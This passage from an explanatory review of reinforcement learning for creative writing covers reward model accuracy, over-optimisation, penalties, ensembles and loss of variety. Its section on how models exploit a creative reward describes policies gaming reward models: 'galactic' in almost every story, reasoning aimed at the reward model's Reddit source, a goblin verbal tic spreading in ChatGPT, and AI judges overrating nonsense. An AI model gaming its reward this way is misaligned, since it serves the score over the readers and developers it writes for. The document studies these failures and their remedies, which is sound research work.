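The earlier section compared reward models by their accuracy on a fixed test set, but accuracy evidently isn't enough to predict how useful a reward model will be in training. In *Rewarding Creativity*, the generative reward model matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of test pairs and the scalar one on 54.1%, and people preferred stories from the policy trained with the generative model. However, the scalar model was a weak baseline, barely more accurate than chance. Jia and colleagues' scalar model was more accurate on creative writing than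 their generative one (64.7% against 57.5%), yet the policy trained with it did no better than the one trained with the generative model, and perhaps slightly worse.

The gains scored by AI deserve more caution. *UniCreative*'s main result comes from WritingBench, a benchmark in which an AI model grades answers to about 1,000 writing prompts. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the highest WritingBench score, 8.87 out of 10, went to a model whose answers had become largely unreadable. *UniCreative*'s models may well have improved, but the score can't show that a person would enjoy reading their answers. Sampling an AI judge repeatedly, as Motwani and colleagues do seven times for each comparison, averages out random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place.

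### Longer stories than the training data

Rajendhran and colleagues trained their model on prompts from 1,388 human stories of at most 4,000 words each. They then asked it for stories of up to 12,000 words to test whether it had learned to sustain a story or only to produce attractive sentences. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the results against the training rubric, which subtracts points for faults and can give negative scores.

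| | All lengths | 8,000 to 12,000 words | Share of requested length at 8,000 to 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 18.5 | −11.8 | 88% |
| GRPO without the human story | 49.7 | 37.7 | not compared here |
| POLARIS | 52.1 | 44.1 | 72% |
| Published human stories | 68.7 | 71.4 | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO with a detailed rubric. The human story added little on average but more at lengths the model had not been trained on. Each version was trained only once, so part of this difference could be due to chance. The trained model also wrote shorter stories than requested, which may have made it easier to keep the plot coherent.

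The same AI judge gave GPT-5.4's own stories 72.4 overall, higher than the published human stories. AI judges have often rated AI writing above the work of good human writers, so this result is a reason to doubt the scale, at least near the top. The two freelancers did not resolve this doubt, since their 20 prompts came from other benchmarks and included a wedding speech and the background section of a paper on supermarket software.

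### Following instructions and writing well

A model can satisfy more of a prompt's requirements without writing better prose. Liao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with several different rewards:

| Reward used in training | WritingBench (out of 10) | Preferred to the reference answer | Complex instructions followed | Simple instructions followed |
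|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Explicit requirements only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Simple average of both | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

AI models scored the first two columns. For the second, Claude Opus 4 judged whether the trained model's answer was better than a reference answer, which human experts had chosen as the best from six leading models. The last two columns measure how well the model follows instructions, such as writing the right number of words or including a required keyword.

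Rewarding either writing quality or instruction-following alone made the model worse at the other. RLMR improved both, but its answers still beat the reference answers only about one time in nine.

RLMR does this by lowering the reward of any answer that breaks a requirement until its advantage is negative. Suppose a prompt sets a limit of 800 words, and the reward model gives four stories 8, 7, 6 and 3, but the first is too long. The smallest penalty that works is

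δ = (*nm* + *nγ* − *S*) / (*n* − *k*),

where *n* is the number of stories, *m* is the highest score among those that break a rule, *S* is the total of all the scores, *k* is the number of rule-breakers and *γ* is how far below the average they must fall. With *γ* = 1, the penalty is (32 + 4 − 24)/3 = 4. The long story drops from 8 to 4, the group's average drops from 6 to 5, and the stories that scored 7 and 6 are now the only ones that training reinforces.

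The length check is all or nothing, so a story one word over the limit fails. This makes sense for an advertisement with a strict limit, but it is harsher for fiction, where an editor might gladly accept a story that runs slightly over.

Following instructions also affected scores in Liao and colleagues' human test. One prompt asked for a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter and specified the opening and closing sentences word for word. The model trained on quality alone wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening, so it lost marks. RLMR's wins over that model must be partly due to such omissions. The judges' content scale also emphasised accuracy, logic and relevance, and mentioned originality only in its description of the top mark.

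Rajendhran and colleagues' two judges praised the trained model's writing for its distinctive voice and risk-taking, but complained about contradictory details and heavy jargon. The model tended to do better than the larger untrained model on fulfilling the prompt and on voice, and worse on coherence and prose craft, though these differences are tentative because the test used only 20 prompts. The judges also agreed more about whether a text fulfilled the prompt than about whether it showed events instead of summarising them. A small human test is therefore likely to miss gains in craft, which are harder to detect than gains in fulfilling the prompt.

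### What companies disclose about their raters

Much of the published work on creative rewards comes from companies, which describe their algorithms in far more detail than they describe the people who labeled the data. Tencent reports that people chose the better of two answers 200,000 times, considering quality, style and adherence to the prompt. Its account omits how many people there were, whether any were writers and how often they agreed.

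Jia and colleagues began with about 30,000 pairs of texts from Alibaba's own preference data. They kept the roughly 10,000 pairs in which an existing reward model gave the preferred text a high score and the other a much lower one. This removes labelling errors, but probably also cases in which people preferred a text that the existing model didn't score highly. They don't say who made the original choices.

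For Alibaba's *Rewarding Creativity*, screenwriters labelled the training pairs and 500 test pairs, and explained their choices on the test pairs. The paper doesn't report how many screenwriters there were or how often they agreed. Without the agreement rate, we can't tell how close the reward model's 68.3% accuracy is to the highest achievable.

None of these accounts describes how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains its own models to write.

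### Reinforcement learning against good books

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to predict each word of good existing writing. Fine-tuning can teach the policy to write sentences it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy already writes at least occasionally. But fine-tuning gives the policy no feedback on its own mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning provides it in every round.

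The evidence for fine-tuning is mixed. In the study of fifty authors, models fine-tuned on an author's complete works wrote short excerpts that experts preferred to imitations by trained writers. When Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on the same stories they used for GRPO, its score fell from 18.5 to −60.6. It also did much worse on benchmarks with other rubrics, so the training rubric doesn't explain the drop.

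The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. The fifty-author study used a much more capable model and gave it the content of each excerpt. The smaller model had to learn to write whole stories from fewer than 1,400 examples. These came from 431 authors, and an AI model had invented the reasoning that accompanied each example. Fine-tuning on books may therefore work well for imitating one author's style over a page but badly for teaching a small model to plan a story.

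The failed model's results also revealed a flaw in EQ-Bench, a popular benchmark. Its standard formula for long fiction would have ranked the failed model above the untrained one, 41.9 to 32.2, because the formula penalises forced metaphors heavily and the failed model hardly used metaphor at all. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore gave all the criteria equal weight.

Most of the other evidence comes from models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models in *Rewarding Creativity* and in Jia and colleagues' human test were fine-tuned first, so their wins show that reinforcement learning can improve a fine-tuned model. Jia and colleagues also trained a model with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning it first. It scored higher than the fine-tuned model on the company's own reward model (3.84 against 3.31) but lower on WritingBench (8.29 against 8.56), and no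 human judges compared the two.

None of the human evaluations of these five systems compared their texts with human writing. Fine-tuning on books has passed such a test with expert judges, though only for short excerpts, so it is the better-supported method for literary style.

### Reinforcement learning against picking the best draft

The other alternative is best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. A rough calculation shows how much it might gain. By the reward model's own ranking, the best of eight drafts beats a new draft from the same model 8/9 of the time. If people agree with the reward model on a share *a* of pairs, they should prefer the selected draft with probability

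(8/9)*a* + (1/9)(1 − *a*).

Choosing the best of eight drafts with the reward model in *Rewarding Creativity*, which has a reported accuracy of 68.3%, would beat the starting model 64% of the time. With Jia and colleagues' reward model, which is 57.5% accurate, the figure would be 56%. After reinforcement learning, the two policies beat their starting models 77% and 60% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Training therefore seems to have gained more than choosing among eight drafts would have, though only slightly more in the second case.

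The estimate assumes that the reward model is equally accurate on all pairs, but the model should be more accurate when the selected draft stands out and less accurate when the drafts are similar. None of the five studies reports a direct test, in which people compare the trained policy's stories with the drafts that the same reward model rates best among several from the starting model.

A model trained with reinforcement learning needs only one draft per request, while selection needs eight. Reinforcement learning can also improve the drafts more, because each round starts from a policy that has already improved. But selection requires no training of the policy, so developers can use it to compare reward models before they commit to a full run. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) compares reward models this way, using tournaments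 among eight drafts, although Claude Sonnet 5 judges the winners. The paper acknowledges that training a separate policy with each reward model would be a stronger test, but this would require several full training runs.

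## How models exploit a creative reward

Policy training makes high-scoring answers more probable, whatever the reason for their scores. A story can score highly because it is good, or because it contains something that the reward model overvalues. Early in training, real improvements such as a clearer plot usually raise the score substantially. Once few such improvements are left to make, further gains come mostly from the overvalued features, which can displace the qualities the judges wanted. The score then keeps rising after quality has peaked, a problem known as over-optimisation.

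### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how policies exploit a reward model. Human judges would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers treated the scores from one of InstructGPT's reward models as the true quality of an answer. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of the labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

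Two formulas fit the gold score well. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Then

best-of-*n* sampling: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α reflects the early improvement and β the damage from over-optimisation. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it is back at the start at about 2.7 times the best distance. Beyond that point the policy is worse than the model it started from, although its proxy score is much higher.

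Choosing the best of a few drafts covers only a small part of this curve. The divergence for best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.2 for eight drafts and 10 for 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a story's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in score is then a gain in quality and the other half is luck, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines. Quality can decline only if the policy reaches kinds of answer for which the reward model's errors are larger or consistently raise the score.

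Larger proxy reward models and more preference labels both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so developers can't use their results to calculate how many expert rankings would delay the peak in the gold score. The results also came from a perfectly consistent gold model, and no panel of novelists would rank answers that consistently.

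Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, follow the same formula as over-optimisation in reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

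### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

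The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT then offered users. Its instructions told the model to be a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

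To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage, but even a small advantage can matter because training applies it repeatedly. If each round raised the odds of a goblin appearing by 5%, the share of answers with goblins would grow from 0.1% to about 12% after a hundred rounds.

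The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions increased with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from one setting to the other. The parallel trends make this a reasonable conclusion, although repeating the training without the reward would provide stronger evidence.

Later training could then reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, so the next model can learn a tic that a reward made common. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

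OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex against mentioning them, and published a command users could run to remove the instruction.

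OpenAI doesn't explain in its account how it calculated the Nerdy reward or whether it used any human judgements. It also doesn't show that answers became worse overall. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and a judge who saw one answer might well have preferred it. The fault was visible only across many answers, and a reward that scores each answer separately doesn't take the others into account.

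### Nonsense that scores well

If developers use an AI judge as the reward, the model they train can exploit the judge's own preferences. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, investigated some of these preferences in OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP news report published in The Star, describes his experiments.

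Heilig began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models many times to rate their literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme versions began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ended with photons whispering prayers. The models consistently rated such nonsense above plainer text, even with their reasoning features on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how they evaluated it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

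These results concern the models as judges, but Heilig has also proposed that OpenAI optimised GPT-5's own prose to please other language models instead of human readers. His experiments can't confirm this, because a model's ratings don't reveal how OpenAI trained it. The models might instead have learned from human writing that dense, obscure language is a mark of serious literature. Testing his hypothesis would require OpenAI's training records, or an experiment that trained some copies of a model against AI judges and others against human judges, then compared their prose. AFP's report contains no response from OpenAI.

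After Heilig published a similar study in August 2025, he noticed that GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". This suggested to him that OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. But the phrases were public by then, so a later model could also have learned them from its training data.

The research had not been peer-reviewed when AFP reported it, and AFP's article includes neither the scores nor any human ratings of the same sentences. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubted that people are so different. Heilig could check this by giving the sentences to experienced fiction editors without saying where they came from.

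*What is Good?* (2026) weakened the vocabulary, rhythm, voice and sentence structure of literary passages, and found that two reasoning models responded much more to structure and voice than to vocabulary alone. This can be consistent with Heilig's result, because damaging one feature of a good passage is a different test from replacing an entire plain text with fragments. An AI judge could ignore a few duller words in a real novel and still overrate a text that imitates experimental prose throughout. The models' stated reasons also didn't always match their scores, so reading an AI judge's explanations may not be enough to find out what it rewards.

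### Stories written for Reddit's reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters against one of LitBench's reward models, which had learned from Reddit votes. In each of 200 steps, the Qwen model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts.

By the end of training, almost all the model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also wrote out its reasoning before each story. The share of this reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model scored only the stories.

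The researchers' remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties during training:

1. Every five steps, a larger AI model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories along with their scores. It looks for faults in the stories that scored above average for their prompt.
2. It describes a fault as a rule that a judge can check on one story. The rule needs evidence from at least two prompts, and a second check rejects rules that overlap with existing ones.
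3. At most one new rule joins the active list. A rule leaves the list when none of the sampled stories breaks it.
4. A smaller AI judge checks every new story against the list, and each broken rule costs the story 0.5 points.

The reward is *r* − 0.5*m*, where *r* is the reward model's score and *m* is the number of rules a story breaks. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a story with a lead of 0.5 has a predicted 62% chance of being preferred, so breaking one rule cancels a modest lead and breaking four cancels a large one.

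GLM 5.2 produced 15 penalties for creative writing. Several penalized padding, such as stories that ran past 2,000 words by repeating the same confrontation or adding one epilogue after another. Others penalized inflated stakes (in one story, a sheep prevented the destruction of a continent), opponents who gave up their position after a short speech, and dialogue that sounded profound but contradicted itself. One penalized garbled text, including stray Chinese characters in English sentences. Fein and colleagues had balanced the training pairs for length, but overlong stories evidently still scored well.

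Some of the penalties are matters of taste. One applies to twists that reveal a character's harmful act was secretly heroic, although Reddit voters often favoured stories with a twist. Another applies to official documents set as blocks in a story. Story B, which consists entirely of overdue notices, could easily break that rule, even though all three experts ranked it first or second. Dynalize therefore replaces some of the voters' preferences with those of GLM 5.2.

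### What the penalties gained

Baldo and colleagues used EQ-Bench to estimate the true quality of the stories:

| | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench score, best version | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| EQ-Bench score, after 200 steps | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward-model score, late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The benchmark score fell 4.1 points from its peak when the policy was trained without penalties, compared with 1.6 points when it was trained with them. Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising during that fall. Late in training, the reward model still scored the policy trained without penalties 1.26 higher than the one trained with them. That gap would correspond to a predicted preference of about 78% for the stories that did worse on the benchmark.

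Stopping training at the right moment would have achieved much of the gain. The best version trained on the reward model alone scored only 1.6 points below the final version trained with penalties. But developers would need a trustworthy measure of quality to know when to stop.

EQ-Bench is a weak substitute for such a measure because it uses an AI grader. Surge AI's experts unanimously rejected a metaphor-laden story that an earlier EQ-Bench grader had preferred. In this experiment, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the stories. If it penalises epilogues more than readers would, the policy would learn to avoid them and then get higher grades from GLM 5.2 for doing so. No people compared the stories, so the experiment doesn't show that readers would prefer the ones written with penalties. The spread of "galactic" is firmer evidence of over-optimisation, because counting a word doesn't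 require judging a story's quality.

A parallel experiment on counselling provides better evidence, although the graders were still AI models. Its reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations, which evidently didn't protect it from exploitation. Without penalties, the policy's score on a counselling benchmark rose to 3.69 out of 6, then fell to 3.37. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, and two other AI judges also found that the penalties helped. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it rose in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening, because the method can only respond to habits that have already appeared.

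### Drift penalties

The standard safeguard is the drift penalty in GRPO and similar methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

A drift penalty limits how much training changes a model, but it doesn't make those changes better. It penalizes a change that makes the prose more precise as much as a change of the same size that only adds galaxies. Baldo and colleagues included such a penalty in their training, and the model still collapsed into galactic stories. Developers should probably keep the penalty because it delays the damage, but they can't use it to determine how much training is too much.

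### Several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores, so that the policy gains less from a mistake that only one of them makes. This works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's errors vary as much as true quality does, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of *c*. With *k* models, the share of a gain in average score that reflects real quality is

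1 / (1 + *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*).

With one model, the share is 50%. With five models whose errors are unrelated, it rises to 83%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it reaches only 63% with five models and 66% with a hundred. Five models trained on the same Reddit votes would all reward the twists that voters like, and could all overvalue the same stories. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and others whose title states that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

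For creative writing, it would make more sense to combine models trained on different kinds of judgement, such as novelists' rankings and lay readers' choices. The developers could use the lowest score instead of the average, so that a story has to satisfy both groups. But this also discourages divisive work. Story D, which the teacher ranked second and the other two experts third, would probably be penalized.

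### Fresh expert labels

A reward model trained before the policy has no labels for the strange stories that the policy will later write. The most direct remedy is to have experts periodically rank the policy's current stories and to retrain the reward model on those rankings. If ranking four stories takes ten minutes and experts earn $70 an hour, as in the earlier estimate, 100 prompts would supply 600 pairs for about $1,170, which is affordable enough to repeat several times during training.

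If every story from the current policy contains "galactic", experts can't penalize the habit by ranking those stories against one another, so each set they rank should also include stories from earlier versions of the policy or from people.

In the closest test so far, which had discouraging results, Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model after adding about 15,000 new pairs to about 30,000 original examples. In each new pair, the preferred reply broke none of the rules and already scored well with the old reward model, while the other reply broke at least one rule. When they trained a policy against the new model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the faults were mostly different from before. Many of the original penalties were for overlong replies, whereas one of the new ones was for replies as short as "Night." The old and new reward models had almost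 the same accuracy on a fixed test set (78.5% and 78.6%), so accuracy on such a test is little help in predicting how a policy will exploit a reward model.

Psychologists didn't choose the new pairs, and the researchers retrained the reward model only once. Fresh expert rankings could correct faults that no AI model had listed, and repeated rounds could catch new faults. This is in principle the most promising remedy, but none of the experiments described here tests it on creative writing.

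### Blind reading by experts

Developers also need a measure of quality that the policy isn't trained on. The safest is to have experts compare stories from the current policy with stories from an earlier version, without knowing which is which. If the experts begin to prefer the earlier version while the reward keeps rising, training has gone too far. Developers need about 200 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%.

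Asking readers only which of two stories they prefer can miss faults they notice. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) compared ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition with stories GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who didn't know the stories' origin recognised the AI versions as kitschy even when they liked them better. The study doesn't describe these readers as experts, and ten pairs is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to ask readers about specific faults as well as overall preference.

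Experts should also read many stories by the same model in one sitting. A reader will probably miss a habit that appears in a tenth of the stories after reading two, but will see it about three times in thirty. Automatic word counts can then show how far the habit has spread, and an audit like OpenAI's can check whether the reward favours it. These checks take little work, but someone has to notice the habit first, as the safety researcher did with the goblins.

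## Why training narrows the range of answers

A verbal habit like OpenAI's goblins can be harmless in one answer but tiresome across thousands, and so can a plot. Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot for a story about a piano that nobody in the house can play, and all get one about a dead grandmother's last melody. Each reader may enjoy it, and a reward model that scores each story separately will give all thousand the same high score.

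If the policy writes story *y* with probability *p*(*y*) and the story's reward is *r*(*y*), the policy's average reward is the sum of *p*(*y*)*r*(*y*) over all possible stories. That average is highest when the policy always writes the top-scoring story. Ten different stories with equal scores get the same total reward as one of them written ten times. GRPO compares the stories in a sampled group only by their scores, so it reinforces a near-copy of the best story as strongly as the original.

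Narrowing the range of answers does no harm with factual questions, such as the boiling point of water, because everyone should get the same answer. But creativity is usually defined partly by originality, and whether an answer is original depends on what else exists. A user who asks for ten ideas also wants them to differ from each other.

Training also needs variety, because GRPO learns from the differences between answers. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) found in *CreativeInstruct* that even on a set of maths problems, GRPO led to a score about 5 percentage points higher when it started from a model they had taught to write more varied text.

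### Typicality bias

In theory, the drift penalty should protect variety, because it depends on the policy's whole range of answers. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability of an answer *y* under the base model, before preference training, *r*(*y*) its reward, and β the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to *p*₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β). Two answers with equal rewards would therefore keep the same relative probabilities they had in the base model.

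Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters upset this balance by slightly favouring familiar text. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like what they have met before and what is easy to process. They model the reward as

*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + α log *p*₀(*y*),

where *q* is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. The best possible policy is then

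*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × e^(*q*(*y*)/β).

If α is zero, the exponent is 1 and typicality has no extra effect. Any positive α raises the exponent, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose the piano story has two equally good endings. In the base model's versions, the family sells the piano 60% of the time, and a burglar stops to play it 40% of the time. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6. Since 0.6⁶ is 0.0467 and 0.4⁶ is 0.0041, the trained policy writes the sale ending 92% of the time and the burglar ending 8%. Raising β to 0.5 would lower the exponent to 2 and give 69% and 31%, but a stronger penalty also limits changes that make the stories better.

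Collecting more labels from the same raters wouldn't remove their bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that predicts raters' preferences perfectly will also reproduce their bias.

By the same formula, training can narrow a policy even without typicality bias. Suppose two endings start out equally common and experts prefer one of them 55% of the time, a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, the trained policy will produce that ending 88% of the time. A reward model that mistakenly scores one of two equally good endings 0.2 higher has the same effect. Removing typicality bias would therefore reduce the narrowing but not stop it.

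### Testing for the bias

*Verbalized Sampling* looks for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of chatbot answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and measured how typical each answer was by its probability under two base models. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for the other. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

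These estimates can't go straight into the formula, because the researchers averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 300 tokens, 0.57 becomes 0.57/300, and with β at 0.1 the exponent is about 1.02, not 6.7. The effect could still be large, because whole answers differ enormously in total probability. If an answer is one standard deviation more typical than its rival, its reward is about 0.35 higher, which at the same β multiplies its odds against that rival by about 33. The burglar example illustrates the mechanism but is not an estimate of its size.

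It is also unclear how much of the measured preference is bias. Equally correct answers can differ in other ways, and if typical answers are also clearer, raters are right to prefer them. In a second test, on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. That test doesn't control for quality at all, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

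None of these tests uses expert ratings of creative work, and experts may behave differently. Ismayilzada and colleagues' two quasi-experts favoured stories with unusual content, while their lay judges marked such stories down. If experts in general favour the unusual, their α is negative, the exponent falls below 1, and training on their rankings would spread out the policy's answers. With an exponent of 0.5, the two endings would move from 60% and 40% to 55% and 45%. That would be a strong reason to pay for expert labels, but two judges are weak evidence that experts in general favour the unusual. Researchers could test this without collecting new comparisons by calculating the base-model probability of texts that both groups have already compared, such as the imitations of fifty authors, and estimating α separately for experts and lay readers.

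### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar current models' answers were. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, then sampled answers from more than 70 models, 50 for each of 100 requests. They used an embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then calculated the similarity between answers from those numbers. Identical answers score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

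In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey". Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both described a phone case as "sleek, without compromising".

These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues treat that only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above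 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same kind of prose. But pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request and style don't explain all of the similarity.

A count of ideas is easier to interpret than an average similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label 2,150 of the original study's metaphors about time, and 90.2% of them involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they do so now. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

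Neither study isolates the effect of preference training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research that comes closer, including a 2024 study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety compared with supervised fine-tuning. It also cites a 2025 study in which base models did better than their trained versions on tasks that need unpredictable output, such as creative writing. Fine-tuning on examples has less consistent effects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that it can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

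### Reward models where people disagree

Jiang and colleagues also collected 18,750 ratings and 12,500 pairwise comparisons, with 25 annotators for every item. They don't present these annotators as experts in writing. Scores from six leading reward models and from AI judges matched the average human rating less closely when annotators disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality.

Some of this decline is unavoidable. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so that an average of 25 has a standard error of 0.2. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect reward model's scores would correlate at 0.93 with those averages. If that standard deviation is only 0.2, the correlation can't exceed 0.71. The result therefore doesn't prove that reward models are worse at judging such answers.

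Cases where people like two answers equally matter most for variety. The reward model should give both answers the same score. If it scores one slightly higher, policy training can amplify that small error until the model gives that answer almost every time.

### AI stories and published stories

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written stories with human ones. They took 10,272 published short stories, had an AI model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the five, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. Its answers agreed well with human answers on a small sample (kappa of 0.84).

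| | AI stories | Published stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |

The researchers also measured how far each story was from the 25 stories most like it. The published story was the most unusual of the six versions for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 16.7% by chance. This probably overstates the difference, because five out of six stories in the collection are AI-written, which gives AI stories more potential neighbours. On a measure without this problem, published stories were still about a fifth further from their own average than each model's stories were from theirs.

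The published stories come from many authors and each AI set comes from one model, so a single prolific author's stories might look just as narrow. The comparison is still reasonable for readers, who can choose among many authors but often use only one chatbot. Switching between chatbots wouldn't add much variety, because the averages of any two AI models were closer to each other than any model's average was to the human one.

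Improving the sentences doesn't solve the problem. The researchers had Gemini rewrite 278 of its stories to remove clichés and overwritten prose, using the method of LAMP, the project whose edits trained the reward model in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. A classifier that used only narrative choices still distinguished the edited stories from human ones almost as well, scoring 93.9 out of 100 compared with 95.5 before the edits. A reward model trained on sentence-level edits would presumably do little to make plots more varied.

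StoryScope measures how unusual the stories are, not how good they are. It also doesn't compare models before and after preference training, so some of these habits may come from earlier stages of training.

### Asking for variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* asked a model five times for a joke about coffee and got the same pun on "mugged" each time. Asking for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different ones. Across several models, this kind of prompt raised a diversity score based on embeddings from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. Crowd workers rated the variety of the jokes at 3.01 on a four-point scale, up from 1.83.

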